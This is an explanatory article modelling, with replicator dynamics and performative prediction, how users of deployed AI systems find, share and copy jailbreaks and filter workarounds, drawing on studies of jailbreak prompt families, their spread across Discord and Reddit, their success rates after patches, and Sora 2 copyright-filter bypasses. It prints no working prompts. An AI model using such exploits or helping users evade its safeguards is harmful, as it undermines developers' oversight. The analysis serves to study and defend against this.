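# How users adapt to a deployed AI system's rules, and which safety policies stay stable

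## What does it mean to treat an AI policy as an environment that users adapt to?

A company that deploys an AI system such as a chatbot also sets rules about which requests the system will fulfil. People learn these rules by encountering them, and some find ways round them that others then copy. Researchers can study this process with evolutionary game theory, a branch of mathematics that models how the mix of behaviours in a population changes as more successful behaviours spread. In this approach, the rules are the environment, and users' ways of dealing with them compete within it, much as traits do in a species.

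The video generator Sora 2 is a small example. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), the company released it with its own app on 30 September 2025, and the product closed on 26 April 2026. At first, OpenAI let people generate copyrighted characters unless the rights holder objected. Soon after the launch, it reversed the rule, and the app declined such requests unless the holder had agreed. The new filter also blocked much else. 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails*, written eight days after the launch, lists Steamboat Willie and Winnie the Pooh, both in the public domain, among the characters that users could no longer generate.

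Some users got past the filter anyway. 404 Media's *OpenAI Can’t Fix Sora’s Copyright Infringement Problem* describes a Reddit forum where many of the posted clips had done so, and where people published the prompts alongside the clips, ready for anyone to reuse. The user who told the site about one such method asked to remain anonymous, for fear that OpenAI would cut off access. (Posting a method is one thing and other people adopting it is another; 404 Media documents the posting.)

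A *policy* is the rule that determines how a deployed AI system, including its filters and account sanctions, responds to requests. The *developer*, OpenAI in this episode, is the organisation that chooses and updates the policy. An *exploit* is a reusable way of using the system to get what the developer means the policy to withhold. A jailbreak, for example, is an exploit of a chatbot's refusals. *Plain use* means making a request openly and accepting the response. Exploits and plain use are both *strategies*, and a strategy's *share* is the fraction of the relevant users who follow it. A *false refusal* is a refusal of a request that the policy ought to have allowed, as when the app declined Winnie the Pooh.

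The *payoff* of a strategy is what it yields a user on average, after effort and expected sanctions. For an exploit one can write it as

payoff = *pv* − *c* − *qL*,

where *p* is the chance that the exploit works, *v* the value of what it obtains, *c* the effort, *q* the chance of a sanction and *L* the loss if the sanction comes. Take some invented numbers. If the withheld thing is worth 10, the exploit works six times in ten, the effort costs 2, and one attempt in twenty leads to a ban that costs 20, the payoff is 6 − 2 − 1 = 3. Suppose plain use yields 1, because the system gives a partial answer. The exploit then pays better. If the developer detects one attempt in five instead, the payoff falls to 6 − 2 − 4 = 0 and plain use wins, although the exploit works exactly as often as before.

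A policy is an environment in the sense that it sets the success rates, effort and risks that determine which strategies are worth copying. The developer controls these conditions but does not choose what anyone does.

### Why a test against one attacker answers a different question

Developers usually test a model by attacking it before release. In *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution*, Raj and Deb (2026) object that most such evaluations run a fixed set of attacks against a fixed model once, even though attacks and defences both keep changing. They propose evolving a population of attacks and a population of defences against each other, scoring every attack against every defence. This is a position paper, and the method has not yet been tried on language models. The attacking population consists of prompts and prompting methods, so even a successful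 trial would measure how strong attacks can become but not how many people would use them.

A policy that does better in an attack test can do worse once users adapt. The test estimates *p*, the probability that an exploit works, but the failure rate the developer sees months later is closer to *p* multiplied by the share of interested users who adopt the exploit. For example, one policy's only exploit might work 90 percent of the time but take so much skill that only 1 percent of interested users bother with it, while another's might work 30 percent of the time but take no skill, so that half of them adopt it. If everyone makes the same number of requests, the first policy lets through 0.9 percent of the requests it should stop and the second lets through 15 percent, even though the second does better in the attack test.

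The attack test is the right one when a single success could be catastrophic, as with help towards a weapon capable of mass killing, because it then hardly matters whether one user or half of them can get that help. The number of users who succeed matters for harms that add up across users, such as infringing videos or bad medical advice, and for judging how soon a rare success will stop being rare.

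In machine-learning theory, *Model Transferability with Responsive Decision Subjects* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a classifier's error on the population that supplied its training data from its "induced risk", the error on the population after people have responded to the classifier. The paper proves upper limits on how much worse the second can be than the first. These limits loosen as people's responses change the population more, so an early test guarantees less the more people adapt.

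### From best response to imitation

Machine learning researchers began to model mathematically how people adapt to a published rule about a decade ago, starting with a much simpler kind of adaptation than the one on the Sora forum. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from a finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. If a school selected pupils by the number of books in their homes, parents would soon buy many books that nobody read. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

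Their model is a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier that accepts or rejects inputs. Contestant knows the classifier and the cost of every possible change to the input, and chooses the option with the highest payoff after subtracting that cost. Acceptance counts as +1 and rejection as −1, so Contestant will change the input only if the change costs less than 2. Jury wants to classify the *original* input correctly, so it has to choose a classifier that anticipates these changes.

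Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the school wants children from homes with more than 100 books and that each extra book costs 0.04. Parents will then buy at most 49. If the school sets the bar at 150, a family with 101 books will buy the 49 it needs, but a family with 100 would need 50 and won't buy them, so the school again sorts applicants correctly. However, families with 101 to 149 books now have to buy books that nobody reads. A developer who tightens a filter until exploits fail can similarly burden people whose permitted requests are wrongly refused.

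Economists call this a Stackelberg game. A leader commits to a choice, and a follower sees it and responds. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader has made the choice that serves it best, given that the follower will make the best possible reply. Hardt and colleagues show that when the cost of a change takes a certain simple form, as it does with the books, an efficient algorithm can come arbitrarily close to the leader's best result. For costs in general, even approximating that result is computationally intractable under standard assumptions. They also explain that secrecy is a weak defence because information about a classifier leaks and outsiders can often work out the rule from its decisions. Chatbot users see such a decision every time the chatbot refuses a request.

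In 2020, Juan Perdomo and three colleagues generalized the problem under the name performative prediction. They assume only that deploying a model with parameters θ produces a distribution of data *D*(θ), so nobody has to specify costs, motives or any other mechanism. *Performative Prediction*, a 2023 survey of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, traces the worry back before machine learning to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast changes the economy it forecasts.

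A model can then be good in two senses. It is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest error on the data that its own deployment produces, so that retraining on those data would leave it unchanged. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model, once deployed, would have a lower error on the data it produced. The optimum is the Stackelberg equilibrium with the developer as leader. A stable model can be worse than the optimal one because its data don't show how people would have behaved under a different model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber.

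Perdomo and colleagues also proved when repeated retraining converges. Let ε measure how far the data move for a given change in the model, β how strongly the slope of the error function depends on the data, and γ how sharply the error curves upward around its minimum. If ε is smaller than γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to it by at most εβ/γ. People must react mildly enough that their reaction undoes only part of the progress from each retraining. The proof assumes an error function with a single, well-curved minimum. Large language models do not have one, so for a chatbot the theorem indicates which factors matter but does not guarantee convergence.

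Neither framework models how long users take to adapt. In strategic classification, the follower responds once, immediately and with full knowledge. In the basic version of performative prediction, a given model always produces the same data, however long it has been deployed. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) removes that restriction by letting the population's next state depend on its present state as well as on the model. In one of the paper's examples, the population moves a fixed fraction of the remaining distance towards its eventual response in each round. If that fraction is a tenth and a round is a week, about 35 percent of the old behaviour remains after ten weeks, and a developer who measures in the first week sees almost entirely old behaviour.

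Memory also changes what retraining can achieve. Brown and colleagues construct a case where the basic theory predicts convergence for any ε below 1, but retraining fails to converge once ε exceeds one half. Since then, the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) has treated the current population as the state of a decision process and each deployed model as an action that changes it. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) covers data that may depend in any way on the whole history of deployed models.

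How fast people adapt matters only relative to how fast the developer does. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with spam. If a filter stays in place for months, spammers do best to write messages that get past it. But if the operator retrains the filter every couple of hours and spammers adapt once a week, they have to plan for how the filter will change in response to their messages.

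Evolutionary game theory explains how people who don't know a rule can come to respond to it. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) applies this approach to bank lending. Earlier work mostly modelled applicants as fully informed and the encounter as a single step, whereas real applicants deal with lenders repeatedly and know only part of how the scoring works. In the paper's model, applicants can fake their information or truly improve their finances, among other options. A strategy spreads when it does better than average, following the standard replicator equation. Applicants need only notice who got a loan and copy what they did, without computing a best response.

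The natural resting point of such a process is a Nash equilibrium, where no one can gain by changing only their own strategy. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2025) gives the version for populations: every strategy still in use has the highest payoff available, given the current share of users following each strategy. If exploits and plain use coexist in such an equilibrium, they must have equal payoffs.

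If payoffs stay the same however many people use each strategy, users who best-respond and users who copy others all end up on the best-paying strategy, provided that somebody was using it to begin with. Users who best-respond find the best exploit at once, but users who copy cannot copy an exploit that no one has found, and they may settle for a mediocre one because its results are easy to see. So a policy with a serious flaw can hold for months, and a policy that looks sound at launch can fail later without any change to the model. If payoffs do depend on how many people use each strategy, copying may lead to different outcomes from different starting points.

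### Which users, and how far the evidence reaches

The population here is the users who want something the policy withholds. Most people who ask a chatbot for a recipe or a cover letter never meet a refusal, and counting them would make every exploit look negligible. If 1 percent of all users want the withheld thing and half of those have adopted an exploit, the exploit's share is 50 percent under this definition, but it would be 0.5 percent if all users were counted. The other users still matter to the developer because false refusals affect them too.

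Users don't have to be skilled attackers to adapt to a policy. *People Who Drink Their Own Pee Are Obsessed With AI* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Facebook group for urine therapy, a pseudoscientific practice, with more than 45,000 members. Some members complained that chatbots disputed their claims, and others told them how to get more agreeable answers. The relevant population is the members who want a chatbot's endorsement. Nobody has published that number, but it is surely smaller than 45,000.

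No published study appears to have fitted a model of this kind to the actual users of a chatbot. The theory comes from neighbouring fields, and its worked examples are mostly about credit, school admission and spam. Two recent papers come closest. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models users and creators of AI systems who imitate whoever does better, but it studies whether users trust a system and whether creators pay for safety. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates 512 users who copy more successful peers when choosing and instructing AI assistants, but the assistants play cooperation games and no real users are involved.

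The borrowed results also differ in how well they apply to exploits. Saig and Rosenfeld assume that users gain when the system classifies them accurately, which is reasonable for medical diagnosis but wrong for someone who benefits from a filter's mistakes. The lending model of Couto and colleagues fits better, since its unqualified applicants gain from the bank's errors. But a bank eventually learns who failed to repay, whereas a developer seldom learns how an answer was used. Fitting such a model to a chatbot would require repeated counts of how many of the interested users follow each strategy, and an estimate of what they gain from each. Developers hold the usage logs that could supply the counts.

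## Do users in fact copy exploits from one another?

Some users certainly copy exploits from one another. People post exploits publicly, and others then post altered versions of the same text, which would be hard to explain without copying. There is little evidence on how many of the people who see such a post go on to use the exploit, which is the question that matters most to a developer.

An exploit spreads by imitation if somebody discovers it and shares it, others copy it, and it works often enough that they keep using it. Discovery and sharing can leave traces on public forums, and researchers can estimate how often posted exploits work by running them against a model. But copying mostly happens in private conversations that only the developer can see.

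The most detailed data on sharing come from 2023, ChatGPT's first full year. Developers have long since replaced the models studied, so the success rates are out of date, but the record of how people shared exploits is still informative.

### Who posts exploits, and where

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts that people posted on 14 sources between December 2022 and December 2023. The sources were three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites that gather prompts, and two existing datasets. They classified 1,405 of the prompts, or 9.3 percent, as jailbreak prompts, based mainly on the posters' own tags.

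These jailbreak prompts came from 803 accounts, 632 of which posted only once. A small core of 28 accounts kept sharing and refining prompts for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. The most active account posted 36 prompts across three Discord servers over 250 days.

The people who post jailbreaks are also a small minority of those who read them. The Reddit jailbreak forum had about 13,500 members, and Shen and colleagues found jailbreak prompts from 183 accounts there, or about one for every 74 members. Presumably some of the other members tried the prompts they read, while others were curious, doing research, or working for the developer.

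*PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) describes a later collection of exploits, covering January to May 2025. The researchers' software searched Reddit, Discord, X, security forums and GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. It collected 198 distinct exploits, of which 43 percent came from Discord, 31 percent from Reddit, 18 percent from GitHub and the rest from the forums. Gasmi and colleagues conclude that people conceive and refine exploits on Discord before these move to slower platforms. Their data can't show this because the study didn't follow any exploit over time, and its diagram of an exploit travelling between platforms is a hypothetical example. The percentages also depend on which servers and forums the software searched.

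The near-duplicates in the data are better evidence of copying than the platform figures. The software removed more than a third of its 312 usable records because they closely resembled another record. Some of these may be one person posting the same thing twice, but one would expect this pattern if people repost what they find.

### Near-copies and delays

Shen and colleagues kept the near-duplicates and studied them. They compared every pair of jailbreak prompts by how many characters one would have to change to turn one into the other, then grouped prompts that were more than half alike. This gave 131 families. (The paper calls them communities, but their members are texts and not people.)

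About nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts. Such a family typically involved two accounts on two sources and lasted 42 days. The 11 largest families averaged 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days. Jailbreak prompts in the collection averaged 555 tokens, or several hundred words. Two people are very unlikely to write half of the same long text independently, so people in the large families copied from one another or from a common original.

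That is direct evidence of copying, but only by people who later posted their own version in one of the places Shen and colleagues were watching. It therefore gives a lower bound on the amount of copying but no upper bound.

The first prompt in the earliest large family of exploits appeared on a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and variants reached other Reddit forums and Discord about a month later. Prompts usually reached the websites last, on average 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord.

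One family that began on Discord took much longer to spread, reaching the websites after 109 days and Reddit after 142. Shen and colleagues read the comments and found that posters had explicitly asked members not to share the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. The posters evidently expected publicity to lead to a patch. A developer who watched only the public sites would have missed these prompts for three and a half months.

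These average delays should be read with care because they leave out families that never spread to another platform, such as those that stayed on one private server. The first post that researchers find may also come well after the first use.

The pattern changed in September 2023, when prompt-collecting websites began contributing more than 75 percent of newly posted jailbreak prompts. Some of their users packaged a prompt with a model as a ready-made service. This matters for theories of imitation because a visitor to such a site can copy an exploit without knowing or observing another user. One page can reach everyone at once, even if few people are using the exploit.

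### Do better exploits spread further?

Under imitation dynamics, people switch more readily to strategies that work better, so they need some idea of how well each one works. In 2023, users had a rough idea because one of the three websites let them vote on whether a prompt worked, and commenters often discussed the same question under shared prompts.

Shen and colleagues' results allow a crude check of whether prompts that work better spread more widely, though the study wasn't designed to test this. They ran five prompts from each of the 11 large families and 129 prompts from smaller ones on GPT-3.5, then the model behind the free ChatGPT. With each prompt, they asked 390 questions that OpenAI's rules forbade, five times each. On average, the large families' prompts got an answer 68.5 percent of the time, slightly more than the 64.4 percent for the others.

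The gap is wider at high success rates. Of the prompts from large families, 67 percent succeeded more than four times in five, compared with 39 percent of those from smaller families. Still, many very effective exploits did not spread widely. Sharing could also make exploits more effective, because people modify a widely copied family more often and some of their changes will improve it.

Effort may also affect which exploits people use. In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) examined 78 jailbreak prompts that one website had gathered by late April 2023. All but two used the type of approach that the researchers considered easiest to construct. The most common pattern worked in 87 percent of attempts, while two rarer patterns of a more demanding type worked in about 93 percent. Extra effort can easily outweigh a gain of six percentage points, so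 the preference makes sense if users weigh success against effort. It also makes sense if they simply reuse whatever prompts are available.

In the same paper, Liu and colleagues tested four numbered versions of one well-known family of exploits. In order of version number, they succeeded in 93, 196, 197 and 200 of 200 attempts. The versions cover hardly any time over which to see a trend of steady improvement by users, because three are dated 25 February 2023 and the last is dated only nine days later.

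Liu and colleagues' explanation is that OpenAI had noticed the older versions and begun to block them. If so, the first version may once have worked as well as the last, which would mean that users replaced a blocked exploit with one that was no stronger. Users adapted either way, but exploits would be getting more powerful only if the later versions were stronger to begin with.

### What a copied exploit yields

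How well a copied exploit works depends on when the user copies it. Shen and colleagues tested three successive versions of GPT-3.5. The figures are the percentage of forbidden questions that each version answered.

| Version | Asked openly | Large families, average | Large families, best prompt | Smaller families, average | Smaller families, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0 | 68.5 | 99.8 | 64.4 | 100 |
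| June 2023 | 41.3 | 67.1 | 99.7 | 61.4 | 100 |
| November 2023 | 41.6 | 10.3 | 47.7 | 16.2 | 86.7 |

In November, the average exploit worked less often than asking without one. The new version of the model refused many messages that contained a known exploit, even when the question was simple arithmetic, which led Shen and colleagues to suspect an undisclosed safeguard. Asking without an exploit worked as often as it did because the questions included topics such as political campaigning and legal opinions, which the model mostly answered anyway. Users had much more to gain from an exploit when they asked about illegal activity, where the March version answered 5 percent of requests without an exploit and 52 percent of requests with one.

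The posts stay online after a patch. The website with the votes stopped updating after May 2023, so anyone who used its ratings that November was relying on votes about a model that OpenAI had since changed. Imitators who judge by old results can go on adopting an exploit after it has largely stopped working. They can also alter it. Slight changes to the blocked prompts restored much of their success, usually within ten attempts, an early example of fixed defences becoming less effective over time.

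By 2025 the success rates of collected exploits look far lower. Gasmi and colleagues tested their 198 exploits on nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic and judged that 2.0 percent of attempts produced harmful content. The models refused 52.9 percent outright, and almost all the remaining replies were ambiguous or only partly compliant. Exploits from Discord had the highest success rate, at 2.8 percent, and those from GitHub had the lowest, at 1.3 percent. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.6 to 4.1 percent.

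Gasmi and colleagues tested each exploit under 71 automatic alterations, some of which may well have broken it. The 2.0 percent success rate is therefore largely a result for texts that no user had posted, and it doesn't establish that copied exploits had stopped working. Their paper also reports success rates of 11.3 percent for exploits it scores as low-risk and 16.9 percent for moderate-risk ones, without reconciling these with the 2.0 percent. This second set of rates rests on 22,152 tests, exactly a ninth of the 199,368 in the full experiment. The figures would roughly agree if the second set counted an attempt as successful whenever it worked on any of the nine models, but the paper doesn't say so.

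People also don't copy at random, so the average success rate of all the exploits on a forum is a poor guide to the success rate of the ones they choose. They can read the comments, pick the exploit that others recommend, and try again when it fails. If every attempt had an independent 2 percent chance of success, 35 attempts would give slightly better than even odds of at least one success. This calculation overstates the benefit of persistence, because repeated attempts with one exploit are not independent, and each one takes effort and risks a sanction.

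### Has the arms race stopped?

Posts show which exploits people share, but not whether others use them. To study actual use, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) pooled 2.2 million chatbot conversations from six public datasets, including ordinary chat logs and transcripts from two contests at the hacker conference DEF CON. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, they asked whether jailbreaks were becoming more elaborate.

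Software scored each side of a conversation for toxic language on a scale from 0 to 1. A conversation counted as a successful jailbreak if the user's and the model's text both scored above 0.5, and as a failed one if only the user's did. This gave 36,288 successes and 73,941 failures. Creo and colleagues then compared a sample of about 104,000 conversations on complexity measures such as length, variety of vocabulary and how far the text can be compressed.

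Creo and colleagues found that jailbreaks hardly differed from ordinary conversations. Users' messages grew no more complex over time, while models' replies became less toxic. The researchers infer that human ingenuity limits jailbreaks while defences keep improving, and that this contradicts the common picture of an escalating arms race.

The results depend heavily on how Creo and colleagues define a jailbreak. Their rule counts an exchange of insults as a jailbreak, but not a polite message that gets a model to explain how to commit fraud. The 2023 data suggest that this rule would have missed almost all the successes of the most widespread family of exploits Shen and colleagues found. They also scored replies for toxicity, using different software but the same threshold of 0.5, and only 0.01 percent of the replies to that family reached it.

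Complexity also has little to do with how hard an exploit is to copy, since pasting a long text takes no more skill than pasting a short one. Users could switch to a new exploit every month, each as complex as the last, and the developer would have to find and patch every one. The developer would then be in an arms race even though the complexity measures stayed flat.

The toxicity of replies in WildChat dropped in June 2023 and then stayed level, apart from a small rise in the last month. WildChat is the only one of the datasets with dates over a long enough period to show a trend. Creo and colleagues attribute the drop to an update of the models. If they are right, the update seems to have done little to prevent exploits themselves, because the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 in Shen and colleagues' tests was almost as easy to exploit as the March version.

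WildChat still provides some evidence against fast adaptation, at least among general users who want toxic text. After June 2023, its users went on writing messages of about the same toxicity, but the replies stayed milder. If those users had been adapting quickly, they would probably have found a way to get the old replies back.

The ceiling also applies to what users come up with themselves. Creo and colleagues call the present balance fragile because researchers might publish more sophisticated attacks that laypeople could replicate. Their optimism therefore depends on laypeople having no better attacks to copy.

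### Are people willing to exploit an AI?

People who know of an exploit may still have scruples about using it. Behavioural researchers have studied a similar choice in games played for money, where a person can take advantage of an AI that has cooperated.

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine such experiments with online workers in the United States. The clearest is a Trust game. The first player can end the game with 30 points for each player or leave the decision to the second player, who then chooses between 70 points each and 100 points for themselves with nothing for the first. Each point was worth two cents.

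When the first player had trusted them, 75 percent of second players shared if that player was a human, and 34 percent shared if it was an AI. Lower expectations of the AI don't explain the difference, since 79 percent had predicted that a human would cooperate and 83 percent had predicted that an AI would.

The gap was smaller in two games where both players chose at the same time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, 49 percent of people cooperated with a human and 36 percent with an AI. In a game where betraying a cooperative partner would have lost the player points, people cooperated with humans and AIs about equally, which suggests they wanted to gain points and had no particular wish to beat a machine. In another game, people who betrayed a partner who had been kind to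 them felt less guilty if the partner was an AI.

Karpus and colleagues repeated two of the games and told half of these participants that the AI earned money for an institution, which is roughly the position of a company's chatbot. People still exploited it in the Trust game, but the effect was weaker in the other game, Chicken.

Later research suggests that people's willingness to exploit AI varies by country. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compares the American sample from 2021 with 600 people in Japan who played the Trust game or the Prisoner's Dilemma. Second players in Japan shared with an AI 56 percent of the time and with a human 66 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Japanese participants who exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans. The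 paper describes exploitation of AI as absent in Japan, but "weaker" would be safer, since samples of this size can't rule out a modest effect.

Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2024), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, found that 402 participants in a Prisoner's Dilemma cooperated almost as often with partners labelled AI (49 percent) as with partners labelled human (52 percent), but their reasons for defecting differed. Participants also predicted what their partner would do, so the researchers could distinguish defection out of distrust from exploitation, where participants expected cooperation and took advantage of it. Exploitation made up 40.6 percent of defections against AI and 29.5 percent of those against humans, or about 21 percent of all choices with AI and 14 percent with humans.

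People played all these games once and without conversation, whereas they talk to a chatbot and come back to it. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, most of them against OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Participants cooperated in 49 percent of rounds when they could not chat with the AI and in 84 percent when they could chat with it once before each game. With chat before every round, they cooperated with the AI at least as much as with another person. When cooperation broke down, the human almost always defected first.

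The payoffs help explain the high figure. After each round the game continued with probability 0.8, so it lasted five rounds on average. Each player earned 30 points a round when both cooperated. A player who betrayed a cooperative partner earned 37 points that round, then 17 a round if the partner stopped cooperating for good. Steady cooperation therefore earned 150 points on average, while betrayal in the first round earned 37 + 4 × 17 = 105. GPT-5.2 did retaliate, and for longer than human players did. Cooperating was in people's interest, and a short chat may have helped them see that.

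A chatbot that only refuses a request has no such power over the user, who can start a new conversation and try again. The closest equivalent is a sanction on the user's account. In the payoff formula, guilt is one of the terms that lower an exploit's payoff, and the one-shot games suggest that for many people this term is small when the other party is a machine. The repeated game suggests that expected consequences can restrain the same kind of people.

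None of these experiments showed participants a trick that had worked for somebody else, so they test willingness but not imitation. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) comes a little nearer to testing imitation. It reports that in groups that received only anonymous totals, the group's behaviour predicted cooperation, but whether a partner was labelled an AI did not. However, people who respond to a group's behaviour may just be returning the treatment they get rather than copying it.

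### From seeing an exploit to using it

Sharing is the best-documented step in the chain. Researchers infer discovery from sharing, so their data omit any exploit that its inventor keeps secret. They have measured success directly, but on their own test questions rather than on what users wanted. They can see copying only when the copier posts a new version, and must infer it otherwise. That inference is reasonable, because the forums had thousands of members, exploits worked more often than not in early 2023, and many people have few qualms about taking advantage of a machine. But it gives no rate of copying, so nobody can say whether an exploit takes a week or a year to reach half of the people who would want it.

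A rise in an exploit's share of a developer's logs would not prove that users were copying each other. Many people may think of an easy exploit independently. Or they may all get it from the same website, in which case the number of people already using it has little effect on how fast others start. To distinguish these explanations from copying, a study would need to record who saw the exploit and when, what they did next, and what similar people did who had not seen it. That would require combining forums' data on what people read with developers' logs of what people typed.

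## How does an exploit spread while the policy stays fixed?

If we assume how users copy each other, we can work out how an exploit would spread, even without a measured rate of copying. In the simplest case, the developer makes no patches and keeps sanctions the same, there is only one exploit, and every interested user either uses it or uses the system normally. The only thing that changes is the share of these users who use the exploit.

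### From a habit of copying to an equation

Suppose each user occasionally compares results with another user picked at random, and keeps their own strategy unless the other user did better. If the other user did better, they adopt that user's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference in results, so they rarely switch for a small gain.

Schlag (1996), in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, considers people who choose repeatedly between options with uncertain payoffs, remember only the latest round, and see one other person's result before choosing again. Schlag looks for rules that never lower a person's expected payoff, whatever the options are. Under every such rule, people switch only to something they have just seen someone else do. Of these rules, the proportional rule brings the largest expected improvement, and it does so with the least switching.

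To get from the rule to an equation, let *x* be the exploit's share, *w* its average payoff and *a* the average payoff of plain use. A comparison can change the shares only if the two people follow different strategies. Plain users look at exploit users in a fraction (1 − *x*)*x* of all comparisons, and exploit users look at plain users equally often. The exploit therefore gains ground if plain users who see the exploit are more likely to switch than exploit users who see plain use. The difference between those two probabilities is (*w* − *a*)/*R*, where *R* is the largest difference that can occur between an exploit user's result and a plain user's. So

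d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(*w* − *a*)/*R*,

where one unit of *t* is the time in which users make one comparison each, on average. Growth is slow when *x* is small, because there are few exploit users to copy, and slow again when *x* is near 1, because there are few plain users left to convert.

Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, derives this equation in elementary steps for a very large population. Apart from the constant *R*, it is the replicator equation for two strategies. The general version, for any number of strategies, is

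d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(πᵢ − π̄),

where *x*ᵢ is the share of strategy *i*, πᵢ its payoff and π̄ the average payoff in the population. With two strategies the average is *xw* + (1 − *x*)*a*. Subtracting this from *w* leaves (1 − *x*)(*w* − *a*), which gives the two-strategy version again.

The replicator equation comes from biology. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, imagined animals that follow one strategy for life and pass it on to their offspring. If the number of animals using each strategy grows at a rate equal to its payoff, each strategy's share of the population follows the equation. Taylor and Jonker also mention that individuals might instead switch to strategies that are doing well. Among chatbot users, an exploit may spread because existing users switch to it or because satisfied users bring in newcomers who use it from the start. Both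 processes can produce the same curve, so a developer can't tell them apart from the shares alone.

### Why the best-paying strategy takes over

The exploit's payoff is

*w* = *s*·*b* − *c* − *q*·*L*,

which is the earlier formula with *s* for the chance of success and *b* for the value of the output; *c* is still the effort and *qL* the expected cost of sanctions. Xie, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes*, use similar terms for people who cheat their way past a decision rule by imitating qualified applicants. They weigh the better odds of acceptance against the cost of cheating and the risk of detection. Detected cheats in their model are simply rejected, whereas *L* can include the loss of an account that the user also needed for other things. Their model describes a single decision and not the spread of a habit.

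If the policy is fixed and users affect one another only by copying, nothing in the formula depends on *x*. The thousandth person to adopt the exploit gets the same payoff, on average, as the first. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, call this constant selection. Selection would no longer be constant if, for example, a popular exploit attracted more sanctions than an obscure one.

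With constant payoffs, the equation is easy to solve. Let Δ = *w* − *a* be the payoff gap, and measure time in units of *R* comparisons per person, so that *R* drops out. The odds of exploit to plain use are *x*/(1 − *x*), and their logarithm changes at the rate (d*x*/d*t*)/(*x*(1 − *x*)) = Δ. The log odds therefore rise linearly, and the odds at time *t* are the starting odds multiplied by *e* to the power Δ*t*.

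This example uses invented values: *b* = 10, *s* = 0.5, *c* = 1, *q* = 0.02, *L* = 50 and *a* = 1. The exploit yields 5 − 1 − 1 = 3 and plain use yields 1, so the gap is 2. If one interested user in a thousand starts with the exploit, the ratio of exploit users to plain users is 1 to 999. It reaches 1 to 1 when *e*<sup>2*t*</sup> = 999, at *t* ≈ 3.45.

| Time units | Exploit's share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
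| 1 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 5.2% |
| 3 | 28.8% |
| 3.45 | 50% |
| 4 | 74.9% |
| 5 | 95.7% |
| 5.75 | 99% |

A developer who checked after one time unit would find fewer than 1 percent of interested users using the exploit, and might reasonably prioritize something else. But by then, more than a quarter of the time it takes for the exploit to reach 50 percent of those users would have passed.

The sign of the gap determines which strategy wins, and its size determines how long that takes. If the developer had launched with a better filter, so that *s* was 0.4, the gap would be 1. The exploit would still take over, but it would need 6.9 time units to reach half the users, twice as long as before. For plain use to win, *s* would have to be below 0.3 or *q* above 0.06. The number of early adopters matters even less than the size of the gap. With the original filter, starting from one user in ten thousand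 instead of one in a thousand delays the exploit from reaching 50 percent by only 1.15 time units.

The same reasoning covers any number of strategies, because the ratio between any two strategies' shares grows or shrinks at a rate equal to the difference between their payoffs. Nearly everyone ends up using whichever strategy has the highest payoff among those present at the start. Similarly, in Saig and Rosenfeld's model, the best-served group of users comes to dominate when a classifier is trained once and never updated.

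A weaker exploit can dominate for a while first, though. Suppose plain use again yields 1, exploit A yields 3 and starts with 1 percent of users, and exploit B yields 4 but starts with one user in 100,000. Exploit A reaches half the population after about 2.3 time units and peaks at 92 percent around time 4.1, when B has about 5 percent. B catches up with A at time 6.9 and then displaces it. A developer who surveyed users at A's peak would wrongly conclude that A was the whole problem.

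### How long is a time unit?

To convert the figure of 3.45 into weeks or months, one needs to know *R* and how often people compare results.

In the example, an exploit user's best result is 9, when the exploit works and brings no sanction, and the worst is −51, when it fails and brings a sanction. Plain use always yields 1, so the largest possible difference, *R*, is 52, and one time unit is 52 comparisons per person. Reaching 50 percent then takes about 180 comparisons per person, which is six months at one comparison a day or nearly three and a half years at one a week.

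People would need far fewer comparisons if they could see reliable averages instead of single results. They would then see only the gap of 2, so *R* could be as low as 2, and every plain user who encountered the exploit would switch. Half the population would be using it after about seven comparisons per person. This is one reason to think the voting system on one of the 2023 prompt websites mattered, since it summarized many people's attempts for visitors.

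How often people reconsider depends on their habits and can't be worked out from the payoff formula. *Nested replicator dynamics, nested logit choice, and similarity-based learning* (2024) models each person as having an alarm clock that rings at random and gives them a chance to switch strategies. For chatbot users, it could ring every time they open a forum, or only when the system refuses something they badly want.

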